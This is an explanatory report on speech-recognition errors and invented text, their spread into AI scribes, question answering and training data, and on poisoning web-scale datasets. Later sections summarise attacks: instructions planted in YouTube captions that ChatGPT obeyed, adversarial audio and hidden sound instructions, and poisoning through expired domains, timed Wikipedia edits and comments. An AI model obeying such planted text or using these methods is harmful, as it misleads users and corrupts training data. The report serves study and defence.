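Chatbots repeated claims about bixonimania that somebody had written, but a transcript can contain false sentences that nobody wrote or said. Speech recognition software mistakes some words for others and sometimes adds fluent text that matches nothing in the recording. A reading system usually receives the transcript without the recording, so it can't check for either kind of error.

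### From sound to words

A modern recogniser first measures how much energy the recording has at each pitch, many times a second. One neural network, the encoder, turns these sound features into a more compact series of numbers that helps to tell words apart. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript token by token. Before each token, it calculates how probable every token in its vocabulary is, given the sound and the text so far. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, write the probability of a whole transcript as a product of these predictions. In simplified form, for a sound X and words w₁ to w₃:

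P(w₁, w₂, w₃ | X) = P(w₁ | X) × P(w₂ | w₁, X) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, X)

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has this design. Some newer recognisers use a complete language model as the decoder.

The text so far helps the decoder choose between phrases that sound alike, such as "the sky" and "this guy". After "clouds covered", "the sky" is much more likely. If the decoder still picks the wrong words, the result is a mishearing, like "San Bernardino harry" in Spoken SQuAD. A mishearing keeps some of the original sound, which may help a reader guess what the speaker said.

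Silence, noise and long pauses can make the system invent words instead. The sound then favours no particular word, so the decoder relies on what usually comes next in its training text. It also predicts each word from the ones before it, so one wrong guess can grow into a sentence. Yan and colleagues found evidence for this in a model's attention weights, which show how much it draws on each part of its input. The model's deeper layers drew largely on the sound for words that speakers had said, but every layer put nearly all its weight on text for invented words.

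*Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch test of a health chatbot in which an older person said "gaat wel" ("it's okay"). One version of Whisper transcribed this as the Dutch for "thank you cordially for watching and until next time". The phrase probably comes from the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Recognisers can also get stuck in a loop and repeat a phrase the speaker said once.

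### Counting the errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. Every error counts equally, regardless of how much it changes the meaning. Suppose a doctor says the six-word sentence "The patient does not have asthma".

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Meaning |
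|---|---|---|---|
| The patient does have asthma | 1 deletion | 1/6, or 17% | Reversed |
| Patient doesn't have asthma | 1 substitution, 2 deletions | 3/6, or 50% | Unchanged |

Evaluators often expand contractions before they count errors. The second transcript then lacks only "the", and the two tie at 17%. Such choices can change which product looks best. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six services on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Whisper beat Amazon's service when the team cleaned up the text very little, but lost to it when they removed fillers, word fragments and repetitions. All six people with aphasia they asked preferred the most heavily cleaned version.

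The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes a patient who was told of nerve damage that a test had not found. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves. An AI scribe, a tool that transcribes a consultation and drafts the medical note, had dropped the word "null".

The word error rate can also exceed 100%. When Whisper transcribed "gaat wel" as a ten-word farewell, it made two substitutions and eight insertions, so the rate was 10/2, or 500%. If nobody speaks, N is zero and the formula gives no result. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts how often Whisper produces any text from recordings without speech.

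For recordings with speech, the hallucination error rate measures inventions separately from other mistakes. Yan and colleagues define it as the number of invented words divided by the number of words spoken. If one transcript of a 100-word recording has five misheard words, and another has all 100 right but adds "he was taking insulin too", both have a word error rate of 5%, but their hallucination error rates are 0% and 5%. Other researchers report the share of recordings with at least one invention, so rates from different studies are often not comparable.

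Yan and colleagues' figures don't fit their definition. They report a hallucination rate of 52% for a model whose inserted words, invented or not, came to only 3.69% of the words spoken. Their figures are more useful for comparing models. Adding layers that refer back to the sound, and information about timing, cut the reported rate by five sixths. When the team then used a larger language model as the decoder, the overall word error rate fell but the hallucination rate rose by almost half.

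### Whisper in 2023

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study of invented text in machine-made transcripts. In April and May 2023, the team ran 13,140 short audio segments through Whisper. The segments came from interviews in which 437 people, some with aphasia, retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The team transcribed each segment twice, because invented text often changed between runs, and looked for passages that differed and were longer than the human transcript. They then checked those passages by hand.

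They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. This method misses invented text that was the same in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher.

The team judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Among all transcripts with invented text, 19% had additions involving violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In one, the software added a "terror knife" and several killings to a story about a boy with an umbrella. False associations, such as made-up names or illnesses, appeared in 13%, and 8% imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or sending them to a website. Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

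Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses and very weak speech took up 41% of the recordings in the first group and 15% in the second. Across all segments, pauses took up only a slightly larger share of those with invented text than of the rest, so they explain only part of the problem. Longer speech also made invented text more likely.

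Koenecke and colleagues gave the same 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would miss any inventions the other services made in different segments. Mei and colleagues, the same five researchers, later checked transcripts that all six services had made in October 2023. They again found inventions only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of segments. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 came from people with aphasia.

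Whisper improved during that year, but in December 2023 it still invented text in 12 of the 187 segments. Some of the drop could be chance, since inventions vary between runs, but only one of 250 randomly chosen segments contained a new invention.

### Newer models

Other speech recognisers besides Whisper also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers on company earnings calls, in which executives speak to investors. Four were versions of Whisper, and three were Nvidia models from the Canary and Parakeet families. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked every transcribed passage that matched nothing in the audio. They found invented text in 23.8% of Whisper large v3's transcripts and 33.7% of Parakeet's, with rates across all seven models ranging from 21.4% to 43.8%. The team chose clips on which the models disagreed most, so these rates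 don't represent everyday use.

Most of the inventions were short, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you". On average, each model's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its inventions. Still, a language model rated more than a quarter of Whisper large v3's inventions as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker had said. Some appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, so a low error rate doesn't rule them out.

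A speech recogniser should produce no text when a recording contains no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large v3 on 301,317 recordings of noise, animals, machines and silence. It produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth. Some outputs credited the makers of subtitles.

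The length of the recording mattered more than the type of sound. In a smaller test, Whisper invented text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. Cutting the same sound to a different length often changed the text. This suggests that the stock phrases come from training rather than from mishearing a particular noise.

Speech recognisers that contain a full language model can also fail by using the model's other abilities. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) tests for translating speech instead of transcribing it and for carrying out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down. A translation may still be a fair account of what someone said, but when a recogniser answers a spoken question, the transcript contains the answer in place of the speaker's words.

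### Unequal error rates

Speech recognition makes many more errors with some people's speech than with others'. Mei and colleagues found that all six services had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for a control group. Rev AI had the lowest rates, 12% with aphasia and 6% without, and Microsoft had the highest, 17% and 9%. The figures are from 2023, although the paper came out in 2026, and the companies have since replaced some of the models.

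The rate also varied widely within the group. Across the services, it was 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who can form sentences but use wrong words or sounds, and 21% for those who struggle to produce words. For people with global aphasia, the most severe kind, it was about 31%. People who depend most on speech recognition because they can't easily type may get the worst transcripts.

Mei and colleagues also found an error rate 4.9 percentage points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, after allowing for aphasia, age, education, pauses and background noise. Age alone need not be a serious obstacle. Van Dijk and colleagues tested recognisers on ten Dutch adults aged 65 or over. Once they removed fillers and punctuation, Whisper large v3 had a word error rate of 6%, while a version with extra training on older Dutch speakers had a rate of 14%. The test used only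 11 minutes of speech, too little to establish how well recognisers serve older people, but extra training evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Medical notes

AI scribes add a second step, in which a language model turns the transcript into a note. An error in the note may come from either step. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients. Two received audio, but the third received a written transcript, so speech recognition can't have caused its mistakes.

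Fox and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 5 to search the 565 notes for errors. They then instructed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 to review the findings and reject any they could reasonably dispute. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this review. Two products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In another consultation, a clinician took back a treatment, but two products recorded it as given. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 surviving findings in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another.

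Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the reviewers' instructions. Under the strict instruction, reviewers accepted 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors as real, and under a lenient one they accepted 79%. If a hospital compares two products by their published error rates, the difference may therefore come more from how the reviewers were instructed than from the products.

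Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports on an audit that tested 20 AI scribes on two simulated conversations. Nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 left out key details. Omissions are especially hard to catch automatically. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models could check what a note contained but did little better than chance at noticing what was missing.

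Doctors also make mistakes in their own notes. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, says it is still unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Healthwatch has heard from several people who found errors that their clinicians had missed.

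### Repairing transcripts

The simplest fix is to cut silence and noise before transcription. A voice activity detector estimates which parts of a recording contain speech and passes only those to the recogniser. Barański and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding other sounds before and after short recordings of speech. Without a detector, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%, which means it made more errors than there were spoken words. A good detector reduced the rate to 8.0%, but an older one reduced it only to 68.3%.

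Deleting loops and known stock phrases from the finished transcript, without cutting the audio, reduced the rate to 17.1%. Adding the good detector reduced it to 6.5%. A list of phrases can't catch every error, because real speakers use some of the same phrases. The team left "thank you" off the list for this reason, although it was the phrase Whisper most often added when nobody had said it.

Another fix changes the recogniser's internal calculations. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, identified patterns in Whisper's encoder that accompany invented text and shifted the encoder's output away from them. For Whisper large v3, this cut the share of their speech-free test recordings that produced text from 87% to 27%, but slightly increased errors on real speech.

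A recogniser that never writes anything would score perfectly on silence, so a fair test also has to include speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) checks that a repaired model still transcribes stock phrases when someone actually says them. *The Null Token Knows* (2026) recommends deciding how harmful invented text is compared with a transcript wrongly left blank, then reporting the rates of both errors. In a medical note, a missing answer could do as much harm as an invented one.

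Confidence scores are based on the probabilities that the decoder gave to the words it produced. Software can use them to flag improbable words for a person to check, or to discard a passage that scores badly. This works better for misheard words that received low probabilities than for fluent phrases that nobody said. For example, after "thanks for", the decoder can give "watching" a high probability even if nobody is speaking.

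Detectors that use more of the recogniser's internal signals do better, but not well enough to be used alone. The best one in HALAS caught 58.5% of the Whisper large v3 transcripts that contained invented text, and 53.9% of its alarms were correct. GPT-4o mini caught slightly more, but only 30% of its alarms were correct, even though it could compare each transcript with the true one.

A language model can also try to correct the transcript afterwards. It may infer that a man who wanted to "bread a new generation of bakers" probably wanted to "breed" one. But it can also add words that nobody said. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) told DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model, to correct Mandarin transcripts and return only the corrected text. The character error rate, which counts written characters instead of words, rose from 5.06% to 53.10%,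 mostly because the model inserted text. In English examples, models continued a story past the end of the recording, repeated "two" over and over, and refused to answer a question about a hotel when they were supposed to correct its transcription.

Fang and colleagues then divided the work into stages. The model first checked each sentence for an error and left it unchanged if it found none. If it found one, it located the suspect word, considered its pronunciation, proposed similar-sounding words and chose one. It could try again if it was unsure, and a final check restored the original sentence if the answer broke the rules. This brought the error rate down to 4.69%, slightly lower than without correction. The model fully corrected 383 faulty sentences but introduced errors into 98 correct ones.

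Newer language models would probably follow the simple instruction better, but a corrector that receives only text still can't tell what the speaker said. "The patient does have asthma" makes sense, and nothing in it shows that the recogniser left out "not".

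## What faulty or tampered transcripts do to training and answers

A wrong word in a transcript may leave an answer unchanged or reverse it. To measure the effect, researchers ask a reading system the same questions twice, once with correct text and once with the output of a speech recogniser. Most report an F1 score out of 100, which gives partial credit to answers that share words with the correct one.

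### The same questions with and without transcription

The transcripts in Spoken SQuAD came from clear recordings, yet they lowered five reading models' average score by about a quarter. When Li and colleagues added white noise, the word error rate rose from 23% to 44% and then to 55%. The score of a model they had trained on transcripts fell from 57.6 to 43.2 and then to 33.2.

People are more likely to speak a short question than a whole article, so in *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) kept SQuAD's written passages and had people read the questions aloud. Google's speech recogniser had a word error rate of 31% on these recordings, and the score of BERT, a language model from 2018, fell from 84.7 to 67.1. With a synthetic voice, the error rate was 17% and the score was 77.0. Many later experiments use synthetic voices, so they may underestimate how much real speech lowers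 scores.

Part of BERT's loss came from missing punctuation rather than wrong words. Recognisers often leave punctuation out, and removing it from the written questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points. Ravichander and colleagues also examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly when they were written but not when they were spoken. Speech recognition had turned 28% of them into nonsense and lost a name in 10%, while 14% differed from the original only in punctuation.

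Newer language models lose little if the transcript is mostly right. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, turned 1,500 Korean questions into synthetic speech, transcribed them with Whisper and gave the transcripts to four language models along with the correct passage. Without added noise, Whisper got about 3% of the characters wrong, and the models' scores fell by about one point. In the loudest noise, it got half of the characters wrong, and the best model's score fell from 87.0 to 58.6. The weaker models lost a similar share of their scores, so a better language model did not make up for the missing information. Telling the models that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors did not help either, and it lowered one model's average score by almost four points.

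Transcription errors seem to harm summaries less than answers to specific questions. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) had four language models summarise meetings from increasingly bad transcripts. The summaries did not get clearly worse until the word error rate reached about 20%, though this threshold ranged from 7% to 30% across models. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions, found that summaries were almost equally good whichever competitor had made the transcript.

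Some of this robustness may come from the scoring. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) compared summaries made from human and machine transcripts of conversations in African-accented English, many of them medical. Scores on a standard similarity measure did not differ significantly, but a language model acting as judge scored the summaries of machine transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average. The effect also depends on the kind of question, since in the Persian tests of *PARSA-Bench* (2026), reading comprehension got steadily worse as transcription did, while multiple-choice reasoning hardly changed.

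### Names, numbers and negations

Shapira and colleagues also tested which errors matter most. They corrected one kind of word at a time in the faulty transcripts and compared the improvement with the number of corrections. For summaries and questions, correcting names usually helped most, followed by other nouns. Correcting only verbs or adverbs usually helped much less.

Names matter even more when a system has to search. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) used questions that need facts from several documents, such as where a film's director was born. If the recogniser garbles the film's title, the system may never find the director. On one set of these questions, a garbled name was involved in 87% to 96% of the cases where a system answered the written question correctly but the spoken one wrongly. Replacing suspect names with similar-sounding ones from the document collection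 recovered only a small part of the loss.

Bao concluded that elaborate search methods make the problem worse. With a synthetic Nigerian-accented voice and a word error rate of 14.5%, simple search lost 10.4 points on one test, from 61.7 to 51.3. A system that linked documents by name and searched up to three times lost 14.2 points, from 73.0 to 58.8. Relative to their starting scores, the losses were closer, at 17% and 19%. The elaborate system also remained more accurate, so these results give little reason to avoid it.

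In medicine, a small rise in the word error rate of transcripts can accompany a large rise in unsafe notes. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added background noise to 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with Whisper and had a language model write the notes. Quiet office, cafeteria and traffic noise raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points, from 16.54%, but the share of notes that GPT-5.2 judged unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. Slightly louder noise gave 25.7%, so the exact figure depends partly on which words the noise covers.

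In their examples, a patient who could climb three or four "flights of stairs" could climb only three or four "steps" in the transcript. Two hours of pain became two days, and a patient who had denied seeing a circular rash was recorded as reporting one. *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a test on Korean-English medical lectures, found similar reversals when software cleaned up the transcripts. The prevention of hypokalemia (too little potassium in the blood) became the prevention of hyperkalemia (too much). The clean-up also fixed errors, correcting Whisper's "annihilation" to "inhalation" in a lecture on anthrax.

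Clinicians' ratings support the view that counting wrong words is a poor guide to harm. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians whether transcription errors in 298 patient statements would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Neither the word error rate nor the other standard measures matched the ratings well. Harm is also harder to define than a wrong word, since the clinicians agreed 79% of the time before discussing their differences.

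Jiang and colleagues tried to make the notes safer by requiring a word-for-word quotation from the transcript for each important statement. In loud ambient noise, this reduced the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5%. This kind of check removes claims that the language model added, but if the transcript has lost the word "don't", an exact quotation will still support the false statement.

### Models that take in sound directly

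Some language models encode sound directly and answer without writing a transcript first. Jung and Choi compared one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with a combination of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B, a closely related text model. The F1 scores below are for the Korean questions.

| Whisper's character error rate | Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from sound |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (no added noise) | 81.3 | 85.0 |
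| 7% | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| 26% | 66.6 | 73.5 |
| 50% | 51.8 | 63.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B scored only 81.9 with the original written questions, so perfect transcripts would not have closed the gap with the Omni model, which was evidently better at this task for other reasons as well. But the Omni model's lead grew from about 4 points to 11 as the noise increased, which suggests that skipping the transcript also helped.

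The same researchers found a similar pattern in smart-home commands (Choi, Jung and colleagues, *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, 2026). In one example, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model tried to switch off the feet, while a model that took in the sound lowered the heating. In the loudest noise, the larger sound model identified the purpose of 33.3% of commands on one test, compared with 26.1% for the language model using Whisper's transcripts. Its advantage was much smaller for details such as names, and a smaller version turned a request for rap music into one for rock, although Whisper had transcribed it correctly.

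Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, got the opposite result with different models. In the loudest noise, Whisper combined with a text model lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy across several tasks, while models that took in sound directly lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. Billa tested Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other team tested only Qwen2.5-Omni. The result therefore depends on the model, and all of these models are now old.

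Billa also found that a model without a written transcript may still produce something like one internally. Billa could read the recording's words from the model's intermediate calculations, and the model's performance collapsed when this information was removed. When Ultravox and the matching system that used Whisper both misclassified a news story, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Most of these shared mistakes occurred despite a correct transcript, so they came from the language model rather than the sound.

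Models that take in sound directly often reason worse from speech than from text. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reduced this gap with extra training. In its tests, an ordinary language model given a speech recogniser's transcripts kept 97% of the score it achieved with written questions.

### Video transcripts as training data

Developers transcribe video to get more text. By late 2021 OpenAI had used up the reputable English text on the internet, according to the New York Times investigation summarised in OODA Loop's *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I*. Its researchers built Whisper, which could turn the speech in YouTube videos into new conversational text. OpenAI reportedly transcribed more than a million hours of video, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*.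 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said transcribing its videos for this purpose would be a "clear violation" of its rules. Google, which owns YouTube, also transcribed videos to train its models, according to five people cited in the Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

A million hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute would contain about nine billion words. That is roughly 12 billion tokens, equivalent to 0.2% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. If one word in twenty were wrong, the transcripts would contain 450 million errors. OpenAI has not published how much of this text it kept, how it cleaned it or how any errors affected GPT-4.

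Developers know the origin of transcripts they make themselves, but they also collect transcripts by crawling the web. Podcasters, broadcasters and public bodies post automatic transcripts on their websites, often without saying how they made them. Filters that check for English, length and a helpful style will let a fluent transcript through. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) describes a more careful collection, labelled as machine-made and with a published error rate of 5.14% on 600 sample clips, compared with 2.57% between two human transcribers.

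Scattered errors probably do limited harm in pretraining, since the model also learns from many correct uses of the same words. A mistake that a recogniser repeats thousands of times is more worrying. A model can learn a nonsense phrase that is rare on the web, as happened with "vegetative electron microscopy", and a stock phrase such as "thanks for watching" could be far more common than that in transcripts of silent video.

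Training on faulty transcripts can help a model read other faulty transcripts. Li and colleagues trained one of their reading models on transcripts instead of clean articles, and its F1 score on other transcripts rose from 50.9 to 57.6, even though it had fewer training examples. The same recogniser made both sets of transcripts, so the model may have learned to cope with that recogniser's mistakes. The experiment covers one narrow task and doesn't show how faulty transcripts affect a general language model.

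### Recognisers that learn from other recognisers

OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings and their transcripts from the internet, but many of the transcripts came from older speech recognisers. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the Whisper team explain that they removed as many of these as they could to keep Whisper from learning "transcript-ese", the peculiar style of machine transcripts.

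Whisper's developers looked for signs that a machine had written a transcript. For example, people rarely write a whole transcript in capitals or entirely in lower case, but some recognisers do. These rules work only when machine transcripts look different from human ones. When the team later inspected the data by hand, they found poor machine-made captions that the rules had missed. Whisper uses ordinary capitals and punctuation, so the same rules would probably miss most of its transcripts.

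OpenAI later trained Whisper on its own output on purpose. Whisper large v3, released in 2023, was trained on 1 million hours of recordings with transcripts of mixed quality and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version, large v2, according to OpenAI's published description. If large v2 wrote "thanks for watching" over a silent passage and nobody removed it, large v3 learned to do the same. Large v3 does produce that phrase when nobody is speaking, but it could also have learned it from subtitles in the original data. OpenAI reported 10% to 20% fewer errors than with large v2, so training on machine transcripts can make a recogniser more accurate overall and still pass on some of the earlier model's errors.

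Recognisers also influence training data indirectly. To build a training set for a voice assistant, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Interaction Model*, turned text into synthetic speech and checked the result with a recogniser. Such a check could reject good recordings in an accent that the recogniser handles badly. The reference transcripts used in tests may also start as machine output. Ellis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write first drafts of transcripts for real patient calls, which people then corrected. Any mistake they missed would stay in the reference, and a recogniser that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

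### Tampered captions and altered sound

The errors so far were accidents, but a video's owner can also change its captions on purpose. Programs that summarise online videos often download the captions because that takes less work than transcribing the sound. In January 2025 Ars Technica reported that a YouTuber called F4mi, tired of other channels using AI to copy her videos, had added unrelated text to her caption files where viewers would not see it. Summarisers that relied on the captions produced nonsense, while a tool that transcribed the sound with Whisper was unaffected. Comparing the captions with a fresh transcript would expose such tampering, but it would mean transcribing every video.

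Captions can also contain instructions. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger added instructions to the transcript of a YouTube video and asked ChatGPT to summarise it through a plugin. ChatGPT wrote the summary, then followed the instructions and told a joke. This single demonstration, on a product that OpenAI has since replaced, shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work on current systems. Developers now train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, with mixed success.

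Words from someone outside the conversation can also end up in the record as the patient's own. When Jiang and colleagues played other voices quietly behind the consultations, GPT-5.2 judged 66.9% of the notes unsafe. In one transcript, a patient with a sore ankle seemed to say "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. Nobody was trying to deceive the system, and the experiment didn't test whether a language model would obey a spoken command.

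An attacker may also change a transcript by altering the recording in ways people barely notice. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made Mozilla's version of the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose, using altered sound that was more than 99.9% similar to the original. They needed full access to the recogniser, and the attack failed when they played the sound through a loudspeaker. Whisper's parameters are public, so anyone can get such access to it. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina and colleagues found a 0.64-second sound that, when placed at the start of a recording, made Whisper return an empty transcript for over 97% of their samples.

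Models that take in sound directly are open to similar attacks. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) hid instructions in a sound file that made PandaGPT, a small research model, write text of their choosing. They gave only a few examples and had full access to the model. An attack on a commercial product whose parameters are secret would be harder, but their experiment doesn't show by how much.

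### Earnings calls

Executives can influence a reading system without tampering with anything, through what they say and how they say it. Companies know that investors use software to analyse their reports and earnings calls. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang estimated how many of a company's readers were machines by counting automated downloads of its official filings.

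Companies with more machine readers wrote filings that software could process more easily. They also used fewer of the words that financial software counts as negative. This change came after a widely used list of such words was published in 2011, which makes it more likely that companies were responding to the software and not just having better years. On earnings calls, their executives spoke in a tone that voice-analysis software rated as more positive and excited.

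The study compares companies and does not observe executives preparing for a call, so it can't prove what any of them intended. It also mostly concerns programs that count words, and swapping one word for another may have less effect on a language model. A perfect transcript would not help, because the executives did say those words.

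## How planted text gets into a training crawl, and what filters stop

Someone who wants to plant text in a model's training data usually has no say in what the developer collects. Hundreds of papers on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the data, then measured the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that an outsider could alter large datasets taken from the web. One of their methods uses abandoned websites and the other uses Wikipedia.

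### Addresses that change hands

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, because the material would take too much storage or raise copyright problems. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with their captions. Anyone training on it has to download the images from the original sites, which may have changed since LAION compiled the list. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anybody can buy the name and put different images at the listed addresses.

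Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and by the day of its release 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

The team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded these lists. The domains returned an error message instead of an image, so the test did not alter anyone's data. The team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulated attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each of ten target pictures, and the model they trained on it mislabelled six of the ten. They searched two datasets for a real attack and found no sign of one,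 since the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who had filled it with adverts.

A checksum prevents this attack. It is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. The publisher of the list includes a checksum for each image, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. Six datasets adopted checksums after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the team added an optional check to the most popular download program. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no checksums.

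Strict checksum matching also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 list, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. Site owners often resize images or save them in another format, and either change breaks the match. A looser checksum tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

Conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those checks.

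These prices and percentages apply to lists of images. Common Crawl and the text collections built from it store the text itself, so a new owner of a domain can't change the copies developers already have. The new owner can still change what the next crawl collects. A checksum would not prevent this, because a new crawl is supposed to pick up changes.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Vandalism on Wikipedia can end up in training data even though volunteers often remove it within minutes. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy the live site in bulk. Instead, it publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia at regular intervals, and developers train on those. If someone adds a false sentence just before the snapshot program reaches an article, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer deletes it ten minutes later.

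A snapshot of the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They also found that, over 18 months of edits, about a third of corrections came more than an hour after the edit they undid. They estimated that if an attacker tampered once with every English article, 6.5% of the false edits would enter the snapshot. In 35 other languages the estimate ranged from about 1% to 25%, and developers of models for those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

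The team made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would block anyone who tampered with articles on that scale. The estimate is more relevant to an attacker targeting only a few articles, but it may be too low for that case because it assumes one attempt per article.

Wikipedia could make snapshots harder to predict by copying the articles in random order. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, so if the copying were spread over 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be safe from a single edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make during that day. According to Carlini and colleagues, editors catch 50% of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The delay would make the data a day older, which matters little for text that developers use for years, but it would not remove a false statement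 that no editor notices. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplied only a tiny share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, most of which came from Common Crawl. An attacker can get text into Common Crawl by publishing a website, as propaganda outlets do, but a developer can block a single site once somebody notices it. Comments let an attacker add text to thousands of sites that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), estimated how often such a comment would reach the final training data:

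P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they took stored pages and replaced genuine comments with planted questions and answers, about 38 words long on average. They then ran the program that extracted the text for Olmo 3's web data, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived. For the third, they applied Olmo 3's filters, which 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. The result is:

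0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The last factor combines three filters (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055). The table follows 100,000 crawled pages through all the stages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 704 |
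| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

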